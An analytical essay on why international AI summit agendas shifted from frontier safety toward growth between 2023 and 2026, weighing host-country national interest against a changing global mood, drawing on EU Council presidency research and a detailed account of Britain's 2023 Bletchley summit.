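# Host-country national interest as an explanation of AI summit agendas

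## The AI summits and how their hosts choose the agenda

Since November 2023, governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park. South Korea hosted the second in May 2024 with Britain as co-host, France the third in February 2025 with India as co-chair, and India the fourth in February 2026. Heads of government, ministers and the chief executives of large AI companies attend. The resulting declarations and company pledges are voluntary. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. The United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

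The summits have continued, but their subject has changed. The first was about frontier AI, which the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined as general-purpose AI models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. By this definition, a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one in 2026. British officials concentrated on two dangers from such systems: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, meaning that an advanced system might not act in line with human values and intentions. Work on severe risks of this kind is called frontier safety. By the New Delhi summit, only one of the seven working groups dealt with safety.

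Each host set out its summit's name and themes in an official notice: the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* and *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the Indian Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

| Date | Host | Official name | Stated themes |
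|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Risks of frontier AI, chiefly misuse and loss of control |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain (Seoul and online) | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation, inclusivity |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Public service AI, future of work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
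| 16–20 February 2026 (planned dates) | India (New Delhi) | India–AI Impact Summit | Three "sutras" (principles): people, planet, progress. Seven "chakras" (working groups): human capital, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience and efficiency, access to AI resources, economic development and social good |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
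| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | – | – |

### What a host decides

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) write that the host sets the agenda and decides whom to invite and what results the meeting should produce. The host's agenda extends from the summit's name to the events held around it.

The summit's name is the simplest example of a host's choice. In June 2026 Katharina Frey, an adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, told the Indian news site ThePrint that the Swiss government had chosen "Geneva AI Summit" because the name fits Swiss neutrality (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026). A name can also reflect a good deal of the host's policy. In *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in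 Washington, Laura Caroli saw the French change of direction already in the switch from "safety" to "action", which Caroli took to mean AI adoption.

Hosts settle their themes well before the summit. The UK government published five objectives on 4 September 2023, eight weeks before Bletchley. India had published its principles and working groups by 25 September 2025, nearly five months before its summit (Digital India, *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives*, 2025). The Swiss cabinet settled its strategic direction on 12 August 2026, ten months before the Geneva summit (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Hosts also decide which topics to exclude. British officials acknowledged misinformation, bias and mass automation as risks but left them off the agenda, saying that existing international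 and domestic processes could deal with them better.

Guest lists have varied even more than themes. Britain invited 28 participants at ministerial level, counting the European Union and including China, and planned for about 100 people. France brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which Caroli noted made consensus much harder but helped France attract investment. India admitted a crowd that Brookings (2026) put at 300,000, though that figure isn't really comparable with attendance at a capped meeting of officials and experts. The guest list also constrains the agenda. Lucia Velasco, the Oxford memo's first author, argued in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* that it would make no sense to discuss the rogue behaviour of some company's latest model with every country in the world. If she is right, a host that invites everybody makes frontier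 safety harder to discuss, whatever its themes.

The host has the least control over the declaration, because it can't make anyone sign. In Paris 61 countries and regional blocs signed, but the United States and Britain did not. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't address the harder questions about national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Since a declaration has to be negotiated, it is a poorer guide to what the host wanted than the summit's name, themes or invitations.

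A host can hold almost any event it likes around the main meeting. Britain arranged four official workshops beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. In Seoul, a second conference, the AI Global Forum, ran at the same time and place as the summit with mostly the same people, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The French programme had more than 100 side events, including a Business Day for companies and investors at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris.

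Hosts face few formal limits in setting the agenda. The summit series has no founding treaty, membership rules or permanent secretariat. Velasco and colleagues contrast this with the annual United Nations climate conferences, which were set up under a treaty and are organised by its secretariat. Even the choice of host is informal. In the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), a January press release, Switzerland confirmed that it was willing to hold a summit and had the money for one, but left the final decision to the Delhi meeting three weeks later. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes a move from ad hoc gatherings to "a more structured, recurring process". But so far the summits have little structure beyond the fact that they recur, and the same passage recommends clearer agenda-setting.

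Hosts have shared some of the work of running the summits. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired the Seoul leaders' session. France had a steering committee of about 30 countries and international institutions. India chaired all seven of its working groups alongside co-chairs from abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment. These arrangements make it harder to infer a host's interests from an agenda, especially in Seoul, where Britain, the previous host, took part as an equal.

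### The host-interest explanation

Besides describing the host's powers, Velasco and colleagues state the host-interest explanation in its plainest form. They write that the main focus of each summit "has largely followed the host country's national priorities" and has not kept to a consistent theme.

The memo's authors were well placed to judge. Henry de Zoete, one of the primary authors, advised the British prime minister on AI until July 2024, led the British work on Bletchley and was one of Britain's two lead negotiators for Seoul. The Oxford group also held a workshop with representatives of the organisers of earlier summits. But the memo is a policy briefing, and its authors state that it is not an academic research paper. Its sentence about national priorities comes in passing, in a discussion of guest lists, with no statistical test or country-by-country evidence. The Velasco memo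 also had few summits to draw on, because it came out on 3 February 2025, a week before Paris. It rests on two finished summits, which had the same 28 participants and the same format, and the plans for a third. The diagnosis also suits the authors' case for reform, since they want successive hosts to plan together and to keep advanced AI at the centre.

They also see a possible benefit in host self-interest. They warn that a rigid structure could stop a host from fitting the event to its national interests, industry needs and political priorities, and the freedom to do so may have helped keep heads of government involved.

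Other observers have reached similar views. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, wrote that the host's "commitment, resources, and priorities" determine a summit's successes and failures, though this is more a claim about how well a summit goes than about its subject. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, described each edition as a tussle between the host country and the AI industry, which implies that companies also influence the summits' direction. All of these writers were watching the same few meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

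"National interest" is too loose a term to test, so it helps to split it into three motives. The industry motive is a host's wish to attract investment or promote its own AI companies. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion at its summit, and Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser in Delhi, told Transformer that one of India's goals was "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world". The brand motive is a wish to be seen abroad in a particular diplomatic role. Examples are Swiss neutrality and India's effort to offer an alternative to the United States and China on technology. The electoral motive is a leader's wish to gain political credit at home. Evidence for this motive is usually thinner. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, mentions posters of Prime Minister Narendra Modi every few hundred metres in New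 Delhi. The posters suggest that somebody wanted Modi to get the credit, but they don't show that this affected any of the summit's themes.

The motives can also conflict. A government courting AI companies has a reason to minimize talk of catastrophe, while one that wants to look like a responsible convenor may welcome it. An appeal to "interests" in general is consistent with either choice, so it does little to explain why a host made one rather than the other.

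The explanation has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the host decides which topics get priority among those that governments and companies are willing to discuss that year. In the strong version, hosts' interests explain the whole change in agendas between 2023 and 2026. The weak version almost follows from the powers described above, and it would be surprising if it were false. The strong version implies that a British government with the priorities of 2023 could have hosted another summit on frontier safety in February 2026, with much the same guests and result. Evidence that India wanted to promote Indian technology supports the weak version but does little to support the strong one.

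### The global-mood explanation

The rival account, the global-mood explanation, is that agendas changed because governments and companies everywhere became less worried about AI risk and keener on growth. On this view, other hosts would have produced much the same programmes as France and India. Singh offered a version of it in the same interview in which he listed India's national goals, saying that conversations "have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that in two years "the worst has not come true". Caroli's account of Paris also fits this explanation. The American vice president, JD Vance, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed about regulation, but both spoke of opportunity. Days later Britain, which had started the series, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. France's hosting can hardly explain all of that. Chatham House also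 saw a general decline in political appetite for global cooperation on AI, which would hamper any host.

### What counts as evidence

Almost any agenda will match some interest of the host country if one looks for the match afterwards. So an interest should count as evidence for the host-interest explanation only if it was documented before the host set the agenda, and if a different host would plausibly have chosen a different agenda.

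The Indian summit shows how the first condition works. The Press Information Bureau's guide to the seven working groups connects each of them to Indian programmes. Under access to AI resources, for instance, it lists a government portal offering more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, at subsidised prices. But the guide appeared on 8 February 2026, and the themes had been public since the previous September, so officials could have written the justification to fit them. Programmes that predate the themes can still count as evidence of a national interest, such as the AIRAWAT supercomputer for shared AI research, which India launched in 2023.

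Dates can also weaken the rival account. Csernatoni observed in *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Carnegie Europe, October 2024) that France was already playing down safety in favour of economic growth. That was a month before the American presidential election, so Donald Trump's victory can't have started France's shift, though a broader change of opinion that began earlier could have.

The second condition is harder to apply. India's list included "safe and trusted AI", but any host's list would probably include a similar phrase. The same is true of the Swiss pairing of innovation with trust, so these themes reveal little about the host. India's stress on giving poorer countries access to computing power and data is more informative, because a country with plenty of both would have had less reason to choose it. Nobody can observe what agenda a different host would have set in February 2025,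 so such judgements have to rely on what other possible hosts were saying and funding in the same months.

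## What earlier research found about rotating chairs

Political scientists have closely studied one rotating chair, the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Ministers from the member states negotiate and adopt EU law in the Council. Governments take turns holding its presidency for six months, during which their ministers and officials chair most of its meetings. Most scholars long thought the job brought a government a lot of work and very little power. Tallberg (2003), in *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, argued that they had underrated its power, drawing mainly on six consecutive presidencies, from Germany's in 1999 to Belgium's in 2001.

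### Adding, structuring and excluding

Tallberg distinguished three ways of shaping an agenda: adding new issues (agenda-setting), giving some issues more attention than others (agenda-structuring), and keeping issues off the agenda (agenda exclusion).

Finland's 1999 EU presidency shows how a chair can set the agenda. According to Häge's (2019) research review, *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, the Finnish government had spent years interesting other governments in a "northern dimension" to the EU's foreign relations. During its presidency, it wrote the idea into its work programme, put it on the agendas of several groups of ministers, and held seminars and a ministerial conference about it. The campaign began years before the presidency, so the government could not have invented the interest afterwards to justify the agenda. An AI summit host can similarly build a working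 group or side conference around a topic it cares about.

Structuring is less visible. The presidency allocates meeting rooms, interpreters and ministers' time, all of which are scarce in Brussels. In a comparison of six legislative decisions, Häge found that presidencies scheduled more working-party meetings on their priorities, involved ministers earlier and more often, and opened talks with the European Parliament sooner. Similarly, a summit host chooses whether a topic gets a leaders' session or a side room. New Delhi kept safety on the agenda but gave it one of seven working groups, so a list of themes can make two summits look more alike than they were.

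The best-known case of exclusion is a directive on scrapping old cars. Governments had informally agreed on it before Germany took over the presidency in January 1999. The German government delayed formal adoption until the end of its term and used the time to gather support for blocking the directive. In 1992, Britain similarly stalled a directive on working time that it disliked. Mareike Kleine, whose study of the British case Häge summarises, argues that a chair that wants concessions for itself has no credibility as a broker, so it does better to shelve the subject. If that holds for AI summits, a host with a very strong stake in a topic may leave it off the agenda to avoid a fight over the wording.

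A government chairing the EU Council can stall a law for six months at most before another government takes over. A topic that an AI summit host leaves out has to wait for the next summit, and the next host can leave it out too. Gaps between summits range from six months to the sixteen planned before Geneva. Outsiders also have difficulty detecting what a host has excluded. Britain named the risks it kept off the Bletchley agenda, but no rule requires hosts to do so.

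### Power over the schedule and power over the text

The most useful distinction in this literature for studying the AI summits is Häge's (2017) between a chair's scheduling power and its proposal-making power. Scheduling power determines how much attention a subject gets. Proposal-making power affects the content of the agreement, because the chair drafts compromises, keeps the negotiating text and decides when to call a vote.

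Governments in the Council mostly accept a schedule that favours the chair but resist a text that does. The Council's handbook for presidencies allows the chair's political priorities to influence the order of business, but requires the presidency to be "neutral and impartial" on substance. This makes sense because a favourable schedule does the other governments little harm, lasts only six months and gives the chair a reason to work hard, while a favourable text does them some harm straight away. Velasco and colleagues' warning against too rigid a structure for the AI summits rests on similar reasoning.

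Tallberg explains more generally why governments give chairs these powers. Without a chair, agendas become overcrowded, and talks can collapse even when a deal is available, because no government wants to reveal how much it would concede. Governments therefore confide in the chair, in private meetings that Brussels officials call "confessionals". The chair then knows more about everyone's limits than anyone else does. In the 2006 book *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, Tallberg concluded that chairs use this position to make agreement more likely and to favour the outcome they prefer. In a 2010 article, Tallberg developed the argument into a general theory of chairs in international organisations.

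### Do chairs follow their national priorities?

Case studies tend to cover famous disputes, so their findings may not hold for ordinary business. In the doctoral thesis *Through the Needle's Eye*, Warntjen (2007) tested the idea on a whole field of policy, environmental law, under 35 presidencies from 1984 to 2001. Warntjen measured each government's interest in the environment by how much attention its parties gave the subject in their election manifestos, then compared this with the share of pending environmental proposals that the Council dealt with during the government's six months in the chair.

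Across all 35 presidencies, there was practically no correlation between a government's interest and the share of proposals it dealt with (r = 0.05). France in 1984 had the lowest interest of any government but dealt with the highest share of proposals, 8 out of 17. Germany in 1994 had the highest interest and dealt with 3 out of 28. When Warntjen removed these two presidencies and Sweden's in 2001, the correlation rose to 0.37, which is statistically significant. Dropping Sweden is defensible because its government scored low on the manifesto measure but stressed the environment more than any other in the speech that opened its presidency. The case for dropping France and Germany is weaker because those two presidencies fitted the theory worst.

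In Warntjen's fullest regression, which covers 28 presidencies, the number of proposals dealt with rose by 15.7 per cent with an increase of one standard deviation in the government's interest (p = 0.057, just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold). Models that did not control for the country's size gave an estimate roughly half as large. Warntjen advised some caution about regressions on so few cases but still read the results as support for the theory. The article version, *Steering the Union* (Warntjen 2007), describes the presidency as a unique opportunity for governments to steer legislation according to national priorities. The evidence seems to support a modest effect in most cases, with some large exceptions.

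The thesis also examines a rough counterpart to the global-mood explanation. If the Council's activity depended on the general climate of opinion, it should have dealt with more environmental proposals when governments on average cared more about the environment. Warntjen found the reverse, with correlations between −0.32 and −0.42 depending on how governments were weighted, and left the puzzle to later research. This doesn't necessarily mean that opinion is unimportant, because an average of party manifestos may be a poor measure of it. There is no obviously better measure of the worldwide mood about AI.

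Häge used the length of working-party meetings instead of manifestos, with data for every policy area from 1995 to 2014. In most areas, changes of presidency accounted for between 10 and 35 per cent of the variation over time in that area's share of meetings. That is a substantial effect for an office that changes hands every six months, but it leaves at least 65 per cent to other causes. It is also an imperfect measure of national interest, because any other event with a short-lived effect during those six months would be counted as part of the presidency's effect. This problem is worse for the AI summits, because there have been only four and each host has held only one.

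*The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, a study of presidency programmes from 1997 to 2017, concludes that the chair still shapes the agenda to a large extent, but that some policies are "stickier" than others and stay prominent whoever presides. The prominence of other policies changes a good deal over time. A host's influence on AI summits should therefore be easiest to find in topics whose prominence varies between summits.

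### Do chairs get a better deal?

Three studies looked at the content of EU laws, all using the same data set from a project called Decision-making in the European Union. The data set covers 66 legislative proposals that were pending around 1999 and 2000. For each disputed issue, it places the governments' preferred outcomes and the actual outcome on a scale from 0 to 100.

A government that gets what it wants may only have been lucky, because others wanted the same thing. To separate power from luck, researchers need an estimate of what would have happened if the chair had had no special influence. One such estimate is the compromise model, a weighted average of what all the governments want:

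outcome = Σ(sᵢ × vᵢ × pᵢ) ÷ Σ(sᵢ × vᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the position of government i, vᵢ is its voting power and sᵢ is the importance it attaches to the issue. Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, added a term for the presidency to this model. They found that chairing increased a government's bargaining power, but only in the final stages. Thomson (2008), in *The Council Presidency in the European Union*, compared the distance between each government's position and the outcome. Outcomes were closer to the position of the government that held the chair when the Council adopted the law than to other governments' positions, even after Thomson controlled for other influences such as voting power.

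In *The Council Presidency*, Warntjen (2008) objected to comparing distances across issues. In the negotiations over Socrates, an EU education programme, the full 100 points represented €2.5 billion of funding on one issue and a change of terminology on another. Warntjen therefore asked only whether an outcome was closer to a government's position than a model had predicted. The analysis covered 1,381 pairings of a government with an issue. It used both the compromise model and the pivot model, a model of hard bargaining in which the government least eager for change, among those whose votes are needed, gets exactly what it wants.

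The effect was fairly large. For a government without the European Commission's support, holding the presidency at the final act raised the chance of doing better than the pivot model predicted from 14.5 to 30.8 per cent, and of doing better than the compromise model predicted from 28.2 to 43.7 per cent. The Commission's support helped a government about as much. Holding the presidency when the Commission introduced the proposal, or when ministers reached their first political agreement, made no reliable difference.

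Warntjen suggests that the chair gains only at the end because it benefits from time pressure combined with its private knowledge of the other governments' limits. Both should be present on the last night of an AI summit. But Häge points out that all these studies share a flaw, because presidencies probably push through the laws they already like and leave the rest to their successors. The outcomes then appear to favor the chair even if it never changed the text. A summit host can't do this so easily, because the date is fixed and the declaration is due by the end. If timing explains most of the EU effect, we can infer little from it about summit declarations.

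Other evidence on the chair's power over the text is mixed. Häge's review cites one study which found that governments received a larger share of EU transfers when they chaired the budget negotiations, and another which found that they used their term to direct more development aid to their former colonies. In the 2000 negotiations over the Treaty of Nice, France put forward "compromise proposals" that in effect restated its own position. But when Germany, as chair, tried to insert a late change into a directive on industrial pollution, the other governments resisted fiercely. And in 2007 a German presidency gave up its own rather accommodating line on Russia to build a common position.

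This research bears mainly on whether a government can pursue its interests from the chair, and much less on the electoral motive. Warntjen's use of manifestos connects what parties promised voters at home with what they later did in Brussels, but neither the manifestos nor the bargaining data can show whether holding the presidency won votes.

### An invented example

An invented example can illustrate how a host and a change of mood could both affect a declaration. Suppose every possible text lies on a scale from 0 (only about risk) to 10 (only about growth). Three invited governments prefer texts at 3, 5 and 6, and each will sign anything within 3 points of its preference. The first will therefore accept texts from 0 to 6, the second from 2 to 8, and the third from 3 to 9, so only texts from 3 to 6 suit all of them.

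Now suppose the host drafts the text and wants every signature. It will pick the point in that range closest to its own preference, so a host preferring 2 gets 3, and a host preferring 8 gets 6. The table adds two variations. In one, all the invited governments shift 2 points towards growth. In the other, their views stay the same, but a guest preferring 8 joins.

| Invited governments' ideal texts | Texts that all will sign | Host preferring 2 gets | Host preferring 8 gets |
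|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 and 6 | 3 to 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 5, 7 and 8 (mood shifts by 2) | 5 to 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 3, 5, 6 and 8 (one more guest) | 5 to 6 | 5 | 6 |

With the original guests, replacing the risk-minded host with the growth-minded one moves the text by 3 points. The change of mood moves it by 2 points under either host. Both can matter, and it takes both to move a declaration from 3 to 8. It is much harder to infer the cause from a single text. A declaration at 5 might come from a risk-minded host after the mood has shifted, from the same host with one extra guest, or from a host that prefers 5.

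The extra guest cuts the difference between the two hosts from 3 points to 1. A long guest list therefore limits what a host can do with the text. It doesn't limit the programme in the same way, because nobody has to sign the programme. The host that prefers 8 can still fill the week with investment sessions, however many governments it invites.

A host could also give up on unanimity. If it lets the government at 3 decline to sign, the other two original guests will sign anything from 3 to 8, and the growth-minded host gets its ideal text. The example omits a good deal, including the possibility that the host misjudges what its guests will accept. But it suggests that the list of signatories is worth reading together with the declaration. In Paris, for instance, France issued its text without the signatures of the United States and Britain.

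### How far the comparison holds

The EU is an unusual place to study chairs, and Tallberg devoted part of the 2006 book to what the EU's experience implies for other negotiations. A Council presidency works under binding rules of procedure and with a permanent secretariat. It inherits unfinished laws and agrees an 18-month programme with two other presidencies. Any government, or the Commission, can ask for an item to go on a meeting's agenda. AI summit hosts face none of these constraints and have no secretariat, so they probably have more control over the programme than any EU presidency. The EU studies may well understate how far a summit's themes depend on its host.

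The direction of the error is harder to guess for declarations. The Council passes binding laws, often by a qualified majority, so a chair can sometimes outvote its opponents. A summit declaration is voluntary, so governments might let the host decide what it says, but they can also refuse to sign with almost no consequences. Summit hosts also have no written duty of neutrality like the one in the Council's handbook.

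EU governments also have a reason for tolerance that most countries at an AI summit lack, because the presidency rotates in a fixed order and every member can expect a turn at setting priorities. Countries volunteer to hold AI summits, and most of those invited will probably never host one. Like the EU, the G7 and the G20 have rotating chairs, but they have no permanent secretariat, which makes them a closer match for the AI summits. Statistics are harder to collect for them, though, because they usually hold one leaders' summit a year, whereas the Council works on many laws under each presidency.

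EU governments have never been entirely satisfied with rotation. In 1981 they set up a troika for foreign affairs, so that the previous and next presidencies could support the current one, and in 2006 they introduced teams of three successive presidencies. In 2009 they took the meetings of heads of government and of foreign ministers out of the rotation and gave them longer-serving chairs. Häge attributes the 2009 reform to the need for continuity, since changing chairs does the most harm where policy needs a long time horizon. Frontier safety arguably needs one, because tests and standards for advanced systems take years to develop, while a host can announce an investment deal and take credit for it within a single summit.

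## Britain in 2023: why the first summit was about safety

Britain had a freer choice of agenda than any later host, because there was no earlier AI summit to continue or correct. Its government had also shown little interest in focusing on catastrophic risks. In March 2023 it published a white paper on AI regulation that put growth ahead of emerging risks. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), reports that ministers thought it "premature" to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Ten weeks after the white paper, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety.

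### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

On 24 May 2023, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. In a joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion, but the statement does not mention a summit.

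TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. The group talked politely about AI and the British economy until Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to the summit Britain was planning, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release.

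The dates don't quite fit, because the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The executives may have signed it earlier, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. Ritchie and colleagues give a different account, in which the executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. So it isn't clear whether the British government or the industry raised the idea first. The subject was not entirely new to Sunak, since Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed him that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

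The UK government committed itself to a summit on AI risk in June and settled on frontier AI as its focus over the summer. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a trip to Washington to meet President Joe Biden. The government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* said the meeting would consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". By 24 August, when *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* named the venue, "including" had become "especially". Three of the five objectives published on 4 September named frontier AI, and the official introduction to the summit then singled out misuse and loss of control.

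### Who narrowed the scope

Researchers and companies were using the word "frontier" before the government adopted it. In 2023 Markus Anderljung and others published a paper on regulating only the few most powerful models, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. On 7 September the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Most of this sequence comes from Ritchie and colleagues' history, which is well informed but not detached, since Anderljung is a co-author.

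Two advisers, Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford, probably mattered a good deal. The taskforce began with £100 million to build "sovereign capabilities" and encourage adoption, but Sunak's government turned it towards safety and appointed Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to lead it. He had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Clifford, an investor in start-ups, was on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies, according to TIME. He helped design the taskforce that spring and later became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. Both men took up their official posts after the June announcement, so they are more likely to have shaped the summit's scope than the decision to hold it.

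An expert board also advised the taskforce. A minister listed its members in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the safety researcher Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Such a group would naturally be interested in severe risks and national security.

Critics suspected that companies had gained most from the new vocabulary. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, who called "frontier model" a moving target that let existing models escape regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, because talks about the models of 2024 were less of a threat to a company selling a chatbot in 2023 than talks about existing models would have been. But it is hard to prove,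 since the companies also agreed to let governments test those future models.

One reason officials themselves gave for focusing on safety was timing. Clifford explained this to MPs a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, its best model at the time, and Clifford expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models they released in 2024. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

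The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, argued that no international discussion had dealt in depth "solely" with frontier AI. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, replied that many well-funded organisations, often with links to technology companies, already worked on catastrophic risks. This only partly answers Donelan, because she was talking about discussions between governments.

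The summit did not keep entirely to its narrow scope. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* included roundtables on misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, but delegates also discussed how AI might affect society more broadly. British researchers showed them that a model gave less ambitious advice when hints in the conversation suggested the user was working class. This was an example of bias, one of the topics that officials had said other forums could handle better.

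### Growth, reputation and votes

The industry motive is clear from the June announcement. The government wrote that AI contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people. It also mentioned the new London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that the American software company Palantir had chosen Britain as its European headquarters for AI development, and quoted five company executives.

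Five days later, in his *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told an industry audience that he wanted Britain to be the best country in the world to start, grow and invest in technology businesses. The safety summit was part of that plan. "Leading on AI also means leading on AI safety," he said.

This interest meets the first condition for counting as evidence because it predates the summit. Ministers had written in the March white paper of making Britain an "AI superpower". The investment news is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic had opened their offices in May, before Sunak announced the summit. In PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, Clifford wrote that British leadership on safety was already attracting talent and investment from the top AI companies. Clifford was promoting the summit at the time and gave no examples.

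The focus on frontier AI also suited the government's growth policy. Emran Mian, a senior official who gave evidence alongside Clifford, told MPs that existing regulators could deal with harms such as breaches of data protection, and that the gap was in safety. A summit about future models therefore let ministers take AI risk seriously without reopening the white paper or asking much of businesses that already used AI.

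Evidence for the brand motive goes back to 2018, when a House of Lords committee looked for a "realistic role" for Britain in AI and suggested that it bring countries together, starting with a global summit in London by the end of 2019. In the 2023 announcement, officials added that leaving the EU "allows us to act more quickly and agilely". At London Tech Week, Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The choice of Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War, fitted the same image. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said it would be home to the global effort on responsible AI.

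But the Lords committee wanted a summit on the ethical use of AI, and it thought the hopes and fears about superintelligent machines were "out of kilter with reality". The brand motive therefore helps explain why Britain wanted to host a summit, but it does much less to explain why the summit was about frontier AI.

Sunak was well behind in the polls, with an election due by January 2025. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill (2023) thought Sunak might see AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy and perhaps as a welcome distraction from problems at home. But Gill advised taking him at his word that the subject mattered, since "the summit is hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner". After the event, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill (2023) still thought voters were unlikely to notice.

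Those are the judgements of one analyst, who cited no polling for them. Even a good poll would show only whether the summit had worked as a campaign event, not whether Sunak had intended it as one. There are some signs that he wanted publicity. He ended the summit by interviewing Elon Musk on Musk's own social media platform, which Gill found oddly deferential. But a two-day meeting of about 100 people on the risks of unreleased software would have been a strange choice if his main aim had been to win votes.

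### Why not an investment summit?

The main difficulty for the host-interest explanation is that Britain's interest in growth could equally well have led it to hold an investment summit. France, for example, combined its 2025 AI summit with a very large investment announcement. If an interest in growth can explain a summit about loss of control as easily as one about data centres, it doesn't explain much about why a host would choose one over the other.

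A defender of the national-interest explanation can answer that safety was the only area where a country of Britain's size could lead. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight. It did have Google DeepMind, a strong research community and a government willing to spend £100 million on the subject. The EU was already writing a general law on AI, and the G7 and the OECD were holding general discussions. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the British government defined the summit's scope precisely, and those bodies had left a gap on frontier safety.

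National interest explains well why Britain did not copy Brussels or Washington, but it explains the timing less well. Britain was the same size and had the same laboratories in March 2023, when its government was putting growth first and leaving foundation models alone. Its lasting interests can't explain why it changed course within ten weeks.

The expert warnings of that spring are a more likely explanation. The letter calling for a pause appeared around the same time as the white paper. The statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war came out eight days before Sunak announced the summit, and the government cited it in the announcement. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as having been in "a state of panic" in June. Opinion was changing in many countries at once, so the global-mood explanation could also apply to the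 first summit, except that governments were then becoming more worried about AI rather than less.

But other governments heard the same warnings and responded differently. On the summit's first day, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, called for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks in a speech at the US embassy in London, Quartz reported. Biden had just signed an executive order that covered discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers as well as frontier models. The speech and the order are about the best available evidence of what another host would have done. An American summit that week would probably have treated safety as one subject among several.

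One weakness of the comparison is that nobody else was offering to hold a summit. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Britain had not "bid" for the event as if it were the Olympic Games, and that the alternative was no summit at all. The warnings seem to explain the summit's general subject, but Britain's wish for a leading role better explains why it took place, and the choices of British ministers and advisers better explain why it was so narrow.

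Sincere concern is harder to separate from national interest, because Sunak would have said much the same in public whichever motivated him. The Downing Street meeting is better evidence of sincere concern than any speech because, if TIME's sources remember it correctly, he raised the risks in private, with executives who had been happy to discuss the economy.

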